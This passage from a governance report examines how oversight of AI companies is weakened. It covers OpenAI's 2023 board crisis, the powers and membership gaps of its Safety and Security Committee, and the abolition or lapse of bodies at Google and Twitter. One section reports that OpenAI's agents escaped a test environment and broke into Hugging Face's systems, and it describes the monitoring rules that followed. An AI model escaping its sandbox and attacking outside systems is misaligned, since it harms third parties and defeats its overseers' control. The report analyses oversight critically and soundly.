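In December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024 but not the report itself.

According to the summary, WilmerHale concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. Taylor told reporters that the review found they had acted in good faith (OODA Loop, 2024). But WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted in haste, without warning important stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

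According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The finding about safety is the most contested.

There are reasons for some caution about the review's findings. The two directors who supervised it got their seats in the settlement that brought Altman back, and outsiders have not seen the report, so they cannot check the summary against it. Sutskever, who had more cause than most to complain, said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but he felt too far removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

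### What the trial added

Much of the evidence about those days became public through *Musk v. Altman*. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. After three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it on May 18 and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). Musk promised to appeal, PBS reported.

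The trial therefore did not settle whether the board was right to dismiss Altman or whether the board was properly replaced, but the former directors did testify under oath. McCauley described resistance to oversight, lies and "repeated crisis events", and said the board doubted that it could trust what Altman told it. She and Toner had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release from social media, which McCauley found "extremely concerning". Toner was less surprised because she was used to the board being poorly informed, but she thought it showed that OpenAI's procedures for important decisions were inadequate. Altman answered that ChatGPT was a research preview built on existing technology, and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months.

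Other testimony was less favorable to the old board. In his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of being dishonest about whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go before the company's deployment safety board, which reviewed new models. In his deposition, Sutskever conceded that he had heard this from Murati, that he had not asked the lawyer whose opinion was in question, and that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view, but had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

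David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, testified that no nonprofit board should tolerate a chief executive who skips a safety review and misleads others about it. He assumed that Musk's lawyers could prove those facts, so his opinion helps explain what such a board is for but can't establish what Altman did.

### A safety check removed, or a failed board replaced?

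Critics of OpenAI say that a safety check was used and then removed in November 2023. The nonprofit's directors were meant to put its mission ahead of investors, and they dismissed the chief executive after concluding that he was withholding information from them. Within two weeks, three of those directors had left the board, and the company's largest investor had helped to vet their successors.

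Defenders of the outcome see a personnel dispute that an inexperienced board handled badly. In their view, the directors were not trying to stop a dangerous model. They acted on allegations they had barely checked, couldn't explain themselves to their own employees, and nearly wrecked the organization they were supposed to protect. On this view, the directors had to leave, and people with more experience running boards replaced them.

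The second account explains the causes better. No testimony or document made public so far shows that the board dismissed Altman to block a particular release, and the board's own statement did not cite safety as a reason. But safety and trust are harder to separate than the WilmerHale summary suggests. Outside directors meet a few times a year and learn most of what they know from management, so if they can't believe the chief executive, they can't tell a safe release from an unsafe one. That is a safety problem even if no current product worries them, and McCauley testified that the board expected the stakes to rise.

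The first account describes the effect better. The board had binding power over the chief executive's job, though not a veto over each release, and its conflict with management was open. The nonprofit's formal authority was the same in December as in October, but two of the three outsiders who had been willing to use it were gone, and every later director knew what had happened to them. Altman told an interviewer, in remarks California Insider reported from the trial, that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn’t quite work". He called this a governance failure of its own.

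Altman testified, correctly, that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its own successors. The directors used their full legal powers at every step, but they did so under pressure from employees, Microsoft and Altman, none of whom had a vote. Toner also said in December 2023 that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). Most of the people applying pressure seem to have wanted mainly to save the company and get their colleague back, but their pressure could weaken oversight of AI even if nobody intended it to.

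The directors reversed their dismissal of the chief executive within a week, and the new board endorsed the reversal in March 2024. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), citing Schizer's analysis of court documents, reported that since October 2025 such a dismissal has required two-thirds of the company's nonemployee directors, instead of a simple majority of the nonprofit's board. Whether two-thirds is more votes than a simple majority depends on the size of the board. Based on the membership that Courthouse News described, the company had six nonemployee directors in May 2026, so either threshold would require four votes. With a seventh, a dismissal would require five votes instead of four.

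## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, 2024 to 2026

Two months after Altman rejoined OpenAI's board, the directors created a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and put him on it. At first, the committee could only advise. By late 2025, it consisted entirely of outside directors and could halt releases. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had also secured OpenAI's promise to preserve that power. The promise spells out protections for the committee's powers in some detail, but it leaves the nonprofit's board almost free to decide who sits on the committee.

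### From Altman's committee to an independent one

The committee started in May 2024 with four directors: Bret Taylor (the chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. OpenAI also appointed five senior employees, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment science. Six of the nine members therefore worked for the company, and Altman was the boss of the other five employees. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes and make recommendations to the full board.

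Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former head of the National Security Agency, joined the board and the committee in June. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, joined both in August. OpenAI (2024) described him as a technical director whose research covers AI safety and the robustness of AI models. Kolter also advised Gray Swan, an AI safety and security startup.

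The larger change came in September, when the 90-day review ended. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an "independent Board oversight committee" chaired by Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman's departure made the headlines (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*), but Taylor and the employees left too. The new committee had a halt right, meaning that it could, "along with the full board", delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

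The nonprofit's directors set out the committee's powers in a unanimous written resolution dated September 15, 2024. Altman was one of those directors, so he must have agreed to it. The board used its control over membership to make the committee more independent, and did not need an outsider's permission. The change also removed the committee's in-house experts, so it now depends on briefings from the company's leadership and regular contact with its safety teams.

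The next announced change came two years later, on September 9, 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The OpenAI Foundation said that in his government role he would recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

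| Date | Directors on the committee | Employees on the committee besides Altman |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Taylor (chair), D'Angelo, Seligman, Altman | Five |
| June 2024 | The same four and Nakasone | Yes |
| August 2024 | The same five and Kolter | Yes |
| September 2024 | Kolter (chair), D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | None |
| September 2026 | The same four and Christiano | None |

The committee therefore appears to have five members today. The Foundation identified Kolter as chair when it announced Christiano's appointment, and Inside Philanthropy lists D'Angelo as a member. The evidence for Nakasone and Seligman is the 2024 announcement, and there is no sign that either has left.

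Four of the committee's five members became directors after Altman became chief executive. The fifth, D'Angelo, voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and is the only director from that time still on the board. Christiano is one of the four counted as co-opted, and he would be an unlikely choice for anyone who wanted a compliant committee, although a co-option score of 0.8 would normally suggest one. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, but stressed that these estimates were subjective. He also wrote that his joining neither endorsed nor criticized OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behavior they can verify.

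### What the California agreement protects

OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The memorandum it signed with the California Attorney General (2025) sets out the conditions. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Five clauses most directly concern the safety committee.

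Clause 9 keeps the committee inside the nonprofit and requires the nonprofit and the company to write the committee's approval right into a contract. The strength of this right is unclear because the clause ties it to the committee's practice before the restructuring, which OpenAI had described as a power to delay releases. That is only a right to halt a launch, so a launch could go ahead while the committee's seats were empty, which it could not do if it needed the committee's approval.

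The contract would presumably settle the matter, but OpenAI had published neither the contract nor the September 2024 resolution when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed its compliance. The two parties to the contract also share most of their directors, and they can amend it between themselves as long as they promptly send the attorney general a copy of any material amendment.

Under clause 10, the committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives everything the company's directors receive. The chair therefore doesn't have to rely on what executives choose to include in the committee's briefings. The clause names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but gives him no fixed term.

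Clause 11 lets the committee require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The clause also requires notice to the attorney general of changes to the committee's authority, but it sets no minimum notice period.

Under Clause 14, a director other than the committee's chair had to be serving only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring. This director did not have to join the committee.

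Clause 19 requires at least 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit consents to any of four things: a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a charter amendment that weakens the nonprofit's special shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The nonprofit must also reimburse the attorney general's reasonable costs of reviewing the notice, including the cost of hired experts. Requiring notice of the first three protects the nonprofit's control over the company, without which the committee would have much less power to enforce its decisions. But the clause does not require notice of changes to the committee's membership.

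The difference between protecting authority and protecting membership shows up when these clauses are applied to steps that a hostile nonprofit board might take.

| Step by the nonprofit's board | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|
| Remove the committee's power to halt releases | Advance notice (clause 11) |
| Amend the contract behind the approval right | A prompt copy (clause 9), and advance notice if the committee loses authority (clause 11) |
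| Abolish the committee | Advance notice (clause 11), and probably a breach of clause 9 |
| Give up the right to appoint the company's directors | 21 days' written notice (clause 19) |
| Replace the chair | No notice, but the new chair must be off the company's board (clause 10) |
| Replace the other members | No notice |
| Add seats to the committee | No notice |
| Leave seats empty | No notice |

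The board could therefore add enough friendly members to outvote the committee's critics without telling the attorney general. The agreement also wouldn't stop the board from putting Altman back on the committee, provided he wasn't the chair. The unpublished 2024 resolution may bar executives from membership, but the directors who passed it could amend it, and a change in who may serve probably wouldn't count as a change in the committee's authority.

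The attorney general could still argue that directors who packed the safety committee to get a dangerous model released were violating their legal duty to act in support of the nonprofit's mission, which clause 5 restates. Under clause 8, committee members may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits, when they decide safety questions. That rule would bind replacement members too. Not For Private Gain argued in 2025 that the attorneys general could intervene if the committee failed to halt a dangerous release for commercial reasons.

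But a lawsuit over the directors' duties would require evidence of their motives, and the attorney general would first have to learn that the committee's members had changed. The company's senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit board's other committees twice a year. The office might learn of a change at those meetings, though perhaps after the release that prompted it. A notice requirement would be much simpler to enforce, because the board would either have sent the notice or not.

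### Whether Delaware fills the gap

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, negotiated similar terms in a separate Statement of No Objection. The Delaware Department of Justice summarized one term as advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance". On a broad reading, that phrase could cover replacing most of a safety committee.

The phrase is probably shorthand for something narrower. Not For Private Gain compared the Delaware terms with California's point by point, and the 21-day notice provisions are nearly identical. Delaware's list covers a change of control, a change of mission and a reduction in the nonprofit's share rights, and omits only California's item on moving the headquarters. Neither list mentions the committee's members. A press release can't add an obligation that the signed terms lack, so Delaware's agreement most likely has the same gap.

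Jennings's office could still ask OpenAI to treat such a change as significant, and OpenAI might rather send a notice than argue with a regulator.

### The second nonprofit-only director

OpenAI had until late October 2026 to find a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. It had still not done so ten months after the restructuring, according to Not For Private Gain. Christiano filled the seat about seven weeks before the deadline. He votes on the nonprofit's board and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

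It is less clear that Christiano satisfies the exact wording of Clause 14, which refers to "at least one current NFP director (in addition to the SSC Chair)", where NFP means the nonprofit. He was not a director when the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. If "current" refers to that date, OpenAI had to take one of its existing directors off the company's board, and Christiano's arrival did not do that. OpenAI seems to have understood the clause this way at first. After the restructuring, it wrote that a second director would "transition to serving exclusively on the Foundation Board", which implies someone who was already a director.

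If "current" means a person who is a director when the year ends, Christiano counts. Delaware's summary also supports counting him, since it requires only that at least two directors, including the committee's chair, are not on the company's board. Even OpenAI's critics have accepted the appointment. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company's compliance, OpenAI met the requirement "but just barely". In 2025, Not For Private Gain had urged OpenAI to appoint a new director with relevant expertise, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

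The narrow reading fits the words slightly better, but an attorney general would have little reason to sue over it now that OpenAI has filled the seat with a specialist in AI risk. Still, following the narrow reading would have made a practical difference. Nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and moving one of them off the company's board would have left eight on both. Three of the safety committee's five members appear to sit on both boards. If the director moved had been D'Angelo, Nakasone or Seligman, most of the committee would now owe no duty to the company's stockholders.

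### How the committee has used its power

The best evidence that the committee has an effect is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay," he told the court. He said that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more information before its final review, and waiting for answers had also delayed the model. The company, he said, had not pushed back.

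This sworn testimony makes it hard to call the committee a rubber stamp. But Kolter is describing his own committee, and the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. The absence of pushback may mean that OpenAI's executives accept the committee's judgment, or that the committee has never asked them to give up much. Delays that management accepts don't show what would happen if the committee refused a major release that the rest of the board wanted.

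On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, according to Not For Private Gain, and the company took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. After the agents crashed an internal server on July 4, OpenAI patched it and restarted the tests three days later.

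OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation, but it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. A right to halt releases would not have helped, because the damage happened during testing. The committee's broader authority covers "model development and deployment", so on paper it could have demanded safer tests. But the committee can't act on problems it doesn't know about, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how far that authority extends in practice.

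The state of OpenAI's safety rules also suggests that the committee was fairly passive. In 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee would approve its framework for judging whether models were safe to launch. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, despite promising to review it at least once a year. Not For Private Gain found that the document did not reflect the committee's power to stop a deployment and lacked specific safeguards for models with the most dangerous capabilities, even though OpenAI had by then placed its Astra model in that category for cyberattacks. OpenAI had announced in August that it would revise the framework and had slowed some training in the meantime. A committee with its own staff might have pressed for the revision earlier.

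Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help it oversee the company, though it had hired people to give away money. The committee's members are part-time directors. Clause 13 of the California agreement requires the company to lend the nonprofit staff and technology for free. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The committee could therefore get help if that board asked for it, but the public doesn't know whether it has.

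Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave critics another reason to worry in his trial testimony. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research, so this may not be his whole view of the nonprofit. Still, "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can halt the company's releases.

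The committee has said little in public. Kolter had not commented on the summer's incidents by the time Christiano was appointed, according to a TechCrunch report published in Ukrainian as *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026). In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the committee and two other bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. The company replied with an internal memo and a public statement, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), but there is no known public reply from the committee.

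### The board behind the committee

The full nonprofit board chooses the committee's members, so the board's makeup matters even when the committee stays the same. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced two new directors, who also joined the company's board: David Vélez, chief executive of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the American bank BNY. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack the same day. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, interpreted the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public, perhaps in 2027.

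Both men run companies that buy OpenAI's products, and OpenAI's website profiles both companies as customers. Not For Private Gain warned that this could create conflicts of interest. The worry is reasonable, though being a customer is a weaker tie than owning shares, and a bank that relies on OpenAI's models has reason to want them secure. The California agreement requires most of the company's directors to be independent, but it lets the company's board judge whether an outside relationship compromises a director. The New York Stock Exchange's test would not necessarily be stricter. The chief executive of a bank with annual revenue of $20 billion would pass its rule on business payments as long as the bank paid OpenAI no more than $400 million a year.

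The appointments also increased the number of outside directors on the company's board from six to eight. Under the two-thirds rule that Shopifreaks reported, dismissing Altman would now take six votes, up from four in May.

Nonprofit-only directors also face financial pressures. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and a warrant that gives it more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain warned that the warrant could bias the committee toward speed when caution would serve the public better. Clause 8 forbids the committee's members to consider stockholders' profits, including the Foundation's. Outsiders can't see whether the members obey that rule, so the group wanted the attorneys general to require the committee to record its reasons in writing at the time of each important decision.

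Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the nonprofit's power over the company's directors and the committee's contractual rights would both continue after a public share sale.

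## Abolishing the body

Abolishing an oversight body usually breaks no rule and, unlike packing it, leaves the company with no votes to win. None of the groups in the following examples had a veto. Google ended an advisory council in 2019 before the council had held a meeting. It had already made a panel of health reviewers redundant by absorbing the unit they reviewed. Twitter dissolved its safety council in 2022. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded an internal team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denies.

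### How a company ends a body

The simplest way is to announce that the body is closed, which for a board committee also takes a resolution of the board.

A company can also merge the unit that the body oversees into a larger one. If a panel was set up to review the health division and the company closes that division, the panel has nothing left to review, even though nobody decided to abolish it.

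A company can also spread the body's work among other teams. Each task still has an owner, so the company can truthfully say that the work continues. But no single group is responsible for all of it, and outsiders may disagree about whether the body still exists.

If the body had a veto, the effect of abolishing it depends on where the company wrote the veto down. Suppose one board resolution creates a safety committee and requires its consent before any model ships. The board can remove both the committee and the requirement by repealing the resolution. If the requirement is in the company's charter, it stays in force after the committee is dissolved, but nobody can give consent. The company then has to amend the charter or rebuild the committee before it can ship a model. If the committee instead has a right to order a halt, dissolving it leaves nobody to give the order, so the charter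 would have to require the company to keep the committee in order to protect that right.

Publicly closing a body attracts more attention than changing its members, and a company that advertised the body will have to explain why it is gone. Mergers and reorganizations attract less attention because companies have many other reasons for them.

### Google's advisory council

Google's council grew out of a dispute with its staff. In 2018, employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon program for which Google supplied AI to analyze drone imagery. Google said it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. On March 26, 2019, Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which would consider hard issues under those principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

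Walker said at the launch that the council would have no power to veto projects, but that its reports "will help keep us honest", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019). Google also planned to publish a summary of the council's discussions. The eight members were to give their own views, not their employers'.

| Member | Position in March 2019 |
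|---|---|
| Alessandro Acquisti | Behavioral economist and privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Bubacarr Bah | Mathematician at the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa |
| Joanna Bryson | Computer scientist at the University of Bath, working on psychology and AI |
| William Burns | President of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and former US deputy secretary of state |
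| Luciano Floridi | Philosopher of digital ethics at the University of Oxford |
| Dyan Gibbens | Chief executive of Trumbull, a drone company |
| Kay Coles James | President of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank |
| De Kai | Computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, working on language and music |

Critics immediately objected to two of the appointments. Gibbens ran a drone company, and Google's work on drones had caused the protests that led to the principles. James drew much more anger because of her positions on gay and transgender rights and on immigration, and because her foundation opposed regulating carbon emissions.

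Acquisti was the first to leave. He announced on Twitter that he would not take up his seat because he did not believe the council was "the right forum" for him to work on fairness, rights and inclusion in AI. *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) dates the announcement to March 30, while *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with ‘Anti-LGBTQ’ Views Off A.I. Council* (Kowitt, 2019) dates it to March 31. He declined to explain further, so it isn't clear whether he left because of James.

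On April 1 a group of employees published an open letter asking Google to remove Kay Coles James. They cited her tweets, including one opposing the Equality Act, a bill to ban discrimination based on sexual orientation and gender identity. They wrote that by appointing her, Google showed that it "values proximity to power over the wellbeing of trans people" and other groups. By late that afternoon 855 employees and 143 other people had signed. The number of employees who signed eventually reached 2,476, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019).

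Google ended the council, known as ATEAC, on April 4. It said that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted" and promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions. The employees had asked Google only to remove James. Closing the council let Google avoid choosing between removing her, which would have angered conservatives, and keeping her, which would have prolonged the revolt and perhaps led other members to leave.

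Some evidence suggests that Google considered politics when it chose the members. MIT Technology Review suggested that the company may have included James and Gibbens to appease critics on the right, and noted that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, met President Trump around the time of the launch. James's own account fits this explanation. In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible* (James, 2019), she wrote that the Heritage Foundation was concerned about reports that Google suppressed conservative voices, and that the invitation had reassured her. She accused Google of having "given in to the mentality of a rage mob" and regretted that the other members would never get to question her about her views.

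Bryson (2019) gave a different account of the selection in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC*. Google told her it had wanted people who knew things its own staff didn't and who would criticize it bluntly, but who could also listen and change their minds. The two accounts are compatible, since a company can want both frank advice and political cover.

Google closed the council a few weeks before its first meeting. Bryson expected the members to spend a full day looking for weaknesses in a draft policy on face recognition, at least a quarter of the time Google had asked of them. She assumed that Google would keep the policy without that test, and thought this would make people less safe, including people in the disadvantaged groups on whose behalf others had attacked the council. She also denied that the council was an ethics board, writing that "there was never meant to be executive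 control of Google by the council."

Her claim about safety is hard to assess. The council might have found a serious flaw in the policy, but Google could have ignored the finding. Walker said at the launch that Google had already chosen not to supply face recognition technology for fear of misuse, so the company was fairly cautious before the council gave any advice.

In 2024 Bryson added a postscript about two of her colleagues. Burns was running the CIA. The Heritage Foundation had replaced James as president in 2021, after criticism from conservatives and Trump's allies. Under her successor it wrote Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. Bryson seems to have meant, though she did not say so, that James was more moderate than her earlier critics had assumed.

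Some outside experts thought that better members would not have been enough. In MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness said such a council needs authority to say no to projects. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics program at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the course of research or products. The writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine such a panel's recommendations blocking what the market demanded, and wondered whether its end was for the best. Nearly all of the public anger was about one of the eight members, but these criticisms would have applied whoever the members were.

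Google's council had no veto and collapsed over a dispute about its membership. It had never given any advice, so it had blocked nothing and had no conflict with management. Google dissolved it under pressure from employees who wanted a narrower change. No disputed product was awaiting the council's review, only the draft policy. The episode therefore shows how easily a company can abolish an advisory body, but it is a poor example of a company escaping oversight.

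### Google's reviews after the council

The council was meant to complement Google's existing internal process for applying its AI principles. Any team could ask for a review. According to Google's summary, reviewers weighed a technology's likely benefits and harms, consulted the company's experts on subjects such as privacy and security, and followed precedent. They then decided whether Google should pursue the application. If a decision might affect several products, a council of senior executives made it.

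Formally, the internal reviewers had more power than the outside council because they could reject projects. But they worked for the company whose projects they judged, and executives decided the cases with the widest effects. There was also no public equivalent of the report the outside council was supposed to publish.

Google also reorganized the Responsible Innovation team, which carried out these reviews. In early 2024 the team lost its founder and leader, Jen Gennai. Google moved 90% of the team to its trust and safety group, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reported that a spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. Such a change could strengthen reviews by bringing reviewers closer to the products, or weaken them by giving reviewers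 other duties. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know how many projects the reviewers rejected before and after the move.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers and Twitter's council

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, set up a panel of independent reviewers for its health division in 2016. The division was building Streams, an app that alerted hospital doctors to signs of kidney injury in patients, and it handled patient records from Britain's National Health Service. The panel was separate from the ethics board that Google had promised when it bought DeepMind. Its members could question staff, commission outside investigations and publish what they found, but they couldn't stop a project.

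In its 2018 report, DeepMind Health's independent review panel asked how far the division could resist if Alphabet, Google's parent company, told it to do something it had promised not to do. That November, Google announced that the Streams team would join a new division, Google Health. DeepMind had designed the panel for a British unit. Google thought it was unlikely to suit a global one, and the panel ended.

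The reviewers had no binding power. Although they had criticized the company, there is no sign that Google absorbed the unit to silence them, and it had an ordinary business reason to combine its health projects. But the merger put the Streams team directly under Google, which was close to what the reviewers had worried about. It also removed the people who had been asking about this, and the transfer went ahead. If DeepMind had signed a contract requiring any new owner of the project to keep the panel, Google would have had to renegotiate the contract or continue the reviews.

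Twitter's Trust and Safety Council was a group of outside organizations that had advised the company on harassment, child safety and similar problems since 2016, though it did not oversee AI. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Three members resigned in protest on December 8, and four days later the company dissolved the council by email, shortly before a scheduled meeting. The members had no veto, and no particular decision depended on them, but some members were in open conflict with the new management. Axon, by contrast, set up a new advisory council after most of its ethics board resigned.

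### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team tested whether its models could contribute to catastrophes, such as a biological attack, and worked on ways to prevent them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after disclosing that its models had attacked Hugging Face. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that responsibility had passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people in charge of biological and cyber risks. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

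OpenAI disputed the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's publication, The Next Web, on August 18. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

Constantin noted that OpenAI did not dispute the assignment of biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. The two sides seem to disagree about whether several specialists who report to the same executive still count as a team. That depends on whether they work together and produce a joint assessment, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether they do. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it. OpenAI's reply in August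 mentioned only a head of safety.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the reorganization, saying it would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. This is a reasonable argument, because safety staff who work alongside a model's developers can find problems earlier and don't have to wait for another department's results. The risk is that they come to depend on colleagues who want to ship the model. CTech also reported that OpenAI had disbanded two other safety-related teams, for AGI readiness and mission alignment, before the Preparedness team.

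The team never had the power to stop a release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 assigned it to run tests, track risks and report monthly to company leaders, the board and an internal Safety Advisory Group. The advisory group could recommend action, but the chief executive appointed its members and could decide without it. Only the board could reverse the chief executive's decision (OpenAI, 2023). Under the *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the advisory group still only made recommendations, and the company's leadership made the final decisions. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said that the board's Safety and Security Committee had the power to delay a release over management's objections.

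Losing such a team can still weaken the committee, because its part-time directors can't test models themselves. Suppose a new model scores just below the danger thresholds for hacking and for improving itself. If different people handle the two risks, each can correctly report that the model passed. A team that sees both results might warn that a model able to improve its own hacking tools is more dangerous than either score suggests. Without that warning, the committee has no reason to use its authority, even though it still has all of it.

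Poor information weakens a power to halt releases more than a power to approve them. A committee whose approval is required can withhold it until someone answers its questions, but a committee that can only halt releases has to notice the problem before the launch. The monthly report to the board in the 2023 framework mattered because it told directors about the risks without their having to ask.

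On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, which is some evidence that the company was still assessing catastrophic risks. It had also paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, remained on hold. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns. Some of the assessment may have preceded the reorganization, but the company was clearly still using the framework.

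OpenAI also gave its staff a new duty to stop work. Automated monitors must alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run or test. The Preparedness team had no such power under the 2023 framework. A rule like this may do more to prevent another Hugging Face attack than a separate team that writes monthly reports, if staff follow it when a pause is expensive. But OpenAI's management wrote the rule and could presumably change it.

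The framework was already out of date before the reorganization, so the reorganization can't be the reason. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra reached that level first. Still, maintaining the framework was one of the Preparedness team's original tasks, so the reorganization may have made it less clear who should write the next version.

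No public evidence shows that the team was in conflict with management before the change, or that a particular release depended on the team's view. Management could reorganize its own staff without asking the board's committee. It probably didn't have to notify California's attorney general either, because the committee's formal authority stayed the same. OpenAI has to present material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework to the committee, but the reorganization wouldn't count as one unless someone also rewrote that document. The committee could settle the practical question by saying publicly who now prepares its risk assessments and whether one person is responsible for combining them.

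## Empty seats and bodies that stop meeting

An oversight body can also lapse, meaning it stops functioning because seats stay empty, nobody calls a meeting or a term runs out. Nobody has to decide on or defend a lapse, and outsiders may not notice for years.

### How a body lapses

Members may leave one at a time, as a director elected by Anthropic's trust did in 2026, or most of them may leave at once, as at Axon in 2022. The body then depends on whoever appoints replacements, who may not do so quickly.

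Slow appointments can leave most of an oversight body's seats empty, even if the company never rejects a candidate. Suppose the members of a five-seat committee each serve for four years on average, and the company takes six months to replace anyone who leaves. If the departures are unrelated, three or more seats will be empty about 1% of the time. If the company takes two years to replace each member, that rises to about 21%.

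Expired terms matter less on a company's board than on other bodies. Under Section 141 of the Delaware Code, directors stay in office until their successors are elected, unless they resign or the stockholders remove them. An outside council has no such rule unless its founding documents include one. Google could have let its 2019 advisory council expire at the end of that year without an announcement.

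A body with all its seats filled can also lose its power if it doesn't meet. Suppose only the chair of a safety committee can call a meeting, and the company plans to launch a model on Friday. If the chair schedules the meeting for the following Tuesday, the committee can't meet in time to halt the launch. The other members could try to act in writing, but by default a Delaware committee can do this only if every member consents, so one member who favors the launch can block such action.

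### Five seats, three departures

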